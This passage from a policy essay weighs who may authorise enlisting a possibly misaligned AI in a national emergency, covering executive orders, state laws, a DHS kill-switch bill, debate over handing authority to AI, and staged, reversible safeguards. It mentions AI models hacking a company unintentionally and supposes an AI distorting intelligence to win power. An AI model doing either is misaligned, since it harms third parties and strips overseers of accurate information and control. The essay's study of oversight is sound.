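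The administration prefers to present this as partnership. When it announced a second executive order and an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But informal cooperation is hard for outsiders to check. Heath (2026, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. By October the government was running what Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*) calls a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so the public could not tell which models it covered.

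In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson suspected that the framers of the Constitution had left out a general emergency power because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Military policy is more permissive. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review of a new weapon in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

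Three states have passed laws that require large developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. Emergency exceptions to these duties would make little difference in the working case, because a developer could fulfil every duty and still hand its model to the army. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. The laws may help the public learn that a model is dangerous, but they do not specify who may decide to use it anyway.

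A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. Such a law would be valuable as long as the switch worked, but in the case this report considers, the government plans to give the switch away.

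### Company, cabinet, parliament and foreign states

A company's executives know the system better than anyone else in the country. They can also act without asking permission, because a review before release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as the fictional OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. But voters cannot remove these executives, who would gain contracts and influence if the state came to depend on their product.

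A company should therefore not be able to authorise the plan by itself, but it might reasonably refuse to take part. If the enemy really is about to massacre the population, however, executives who refuse are withholding the only defence, and nobody elected them to make that decision. They should at least tell the government everything their evaluators found, including findings that would hurt sales.

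A head of government has a much better claim. He is answerable to voters, sees the intelligence and can act quickly. He also has the most to gain, and good intelligence services do not guarantee good judgment. Walzer recalls that the Bush administration's most important stated reason for invading Iraq in 2003 was that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction or would soon be able to make them. In fact, inspections and sanctions had already stopped him. A leader may need to act alone for a few days, but that is a reason to let him take steps that others can undo, such as moving troops or putting the AI's data centres under guard.

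A legislature is slower, but some of its members lose power by approving an emergency, so their approval is more credible. It can meet in secret if publicity would help the enemy. Its main weakness, which courts share, is that it gets most of its information from the executive. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity required the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the claim. Gross also warns that later courts can apply such rulings after the danger has passed.

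Other states have a strong claim to be heard, since the plan would endanger their citizens too. It follows from the 1997 ruling that they need not accept the government's word. But the enemy is one of the states that a misaligned AI might harm, and it can't have a veto over its victim's defence. Neutral states are better placed to judge, provided they don't hope to gain from the result.

Neutral states that asked a threatened country to give up a dangerous rescue would also owe it safer help. Walzer notes that several governments opposed the invasion of Iraq because containment was working, but left the United States to do nearly all the containing. He thinks the war would have been harder to start if they had shared the burden. If neutral states likewise offered no help, the threatened country's government could reasonably give their objection less weight, though their citizens would be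 in just as much danger.

### Leaving the judgment to an AI

An AI wiser than its makers might seem the best judge of whether an emergency is supreme. Leading developers quarrelled publicly over this idea in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. The article also quoted Amodei. In February he had said that people would want to hand AI the decisions on which lives and safety depend, and had argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

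Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently, and said society should never sacrifice self-determination for "efficiency or security". He accused Axios, which had published the report, of confusing AI that governs with AI that does a task such as driving a car or designing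 a drug. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but the working case involves both. Winning the war is a task, but to do it the AI would receive a say over factories, money and personnel, and nobody could dismiss it. Amodei's principle, taken literally, would forbid this arrangement even to save the state, which would put him close to the absolutists. He was not discussing supreme emergencies, so it's unclear whether he would go that far.

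An AI could not build up a record of good judgment about supreme emergencies before a government had to rely on it, because such emergencies are so rare that Walzer has only one clear example. People who favour handing over decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars, and argue that it is irrational to keep driving once the cars are statistically safer than human drivers. This may be right about cars, because their safety can be measured over millions of journeys.

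A simpler objection in the working case is that the AI would be judging whether to give itself power. It could still supply evidence, as an interested witness does in court, but the ministers would have to check that evidence by other means. They should be especially careful with intelligence reports it has handled, because an AI that wanted the government to enlist it could make the enemy look closer than it was.

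### Safeguards for a decision that cannot be undone

Several of these theories let a government act first and leave its mistakes to be corrected later. Locke leaves the people free to revolt, Gross asks them to judge the act afterwards, and the International Court may rule years after the event. These remedies don't help if the AI has taken control and is trying to keep it.

Ackerman's timetable fails for a different reason, which is that most of the danger in enlisting an AI comes on the first day. The timetable requires the smallest majority at the beginning, when people are most frightened, and 80% only after about half a year. That makes sense for detention powers, which do more damage the longer they last. With an AI, by the time the government needed 80%, a vote might come too late to undo the harm.

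The obvious remedy is to require an 80% vote at the start for any measure that a government can't reverse. But a frightened legislature might easily reach 80%. Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance, passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House of Representatives by 357 to 66, or 84%. The requirement could also be dangerous, since just over a fifth of the members could block the only defence against a real massacre.

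Requiring a second, independent judge to agree would probably do more good than requiring a larger majority. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that governments make 100 claims of supreme emergency, of which 10 are true. A cabinet that approves 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones will approve 9 true claims and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of the emergencies it recognizes are not real. If an independent second body with the same error rates must also agree, about 8 true claims and fewer than 4 false ones survive. The share of false emergencies falls to less than a third, though about one more true claim is rejected.

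This works only if the two bodies make their mistakes independently. If both read the same intelligence summary, the second vote adds very little. The legislators would need their own technical advisers, direct access to the evaluators, and some source of information about the enemy that had not passed through the AI. Orend's rule of publicity and Ignatieff's demand for open scrutiny serve the same purpose, though a government at war could meet them only in part. It could inform a committee that included its political opponents, and perhaps also a neutral state, without informing the enemy.

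The government can also try to make the decision reversible. It could begin by taking the AI's advice while officers give the orders, then let the AI run a single defence such as missile interception, and keep the off switch throughout. Each stage would end automatically unless the legislature renewed it. The general staff may object that the plan works only if the AI is given control of everything at once. That may be true, but the plan came from the AI, and the staff should find out whether anyone else can confirm that it would fail if carried out in stages.
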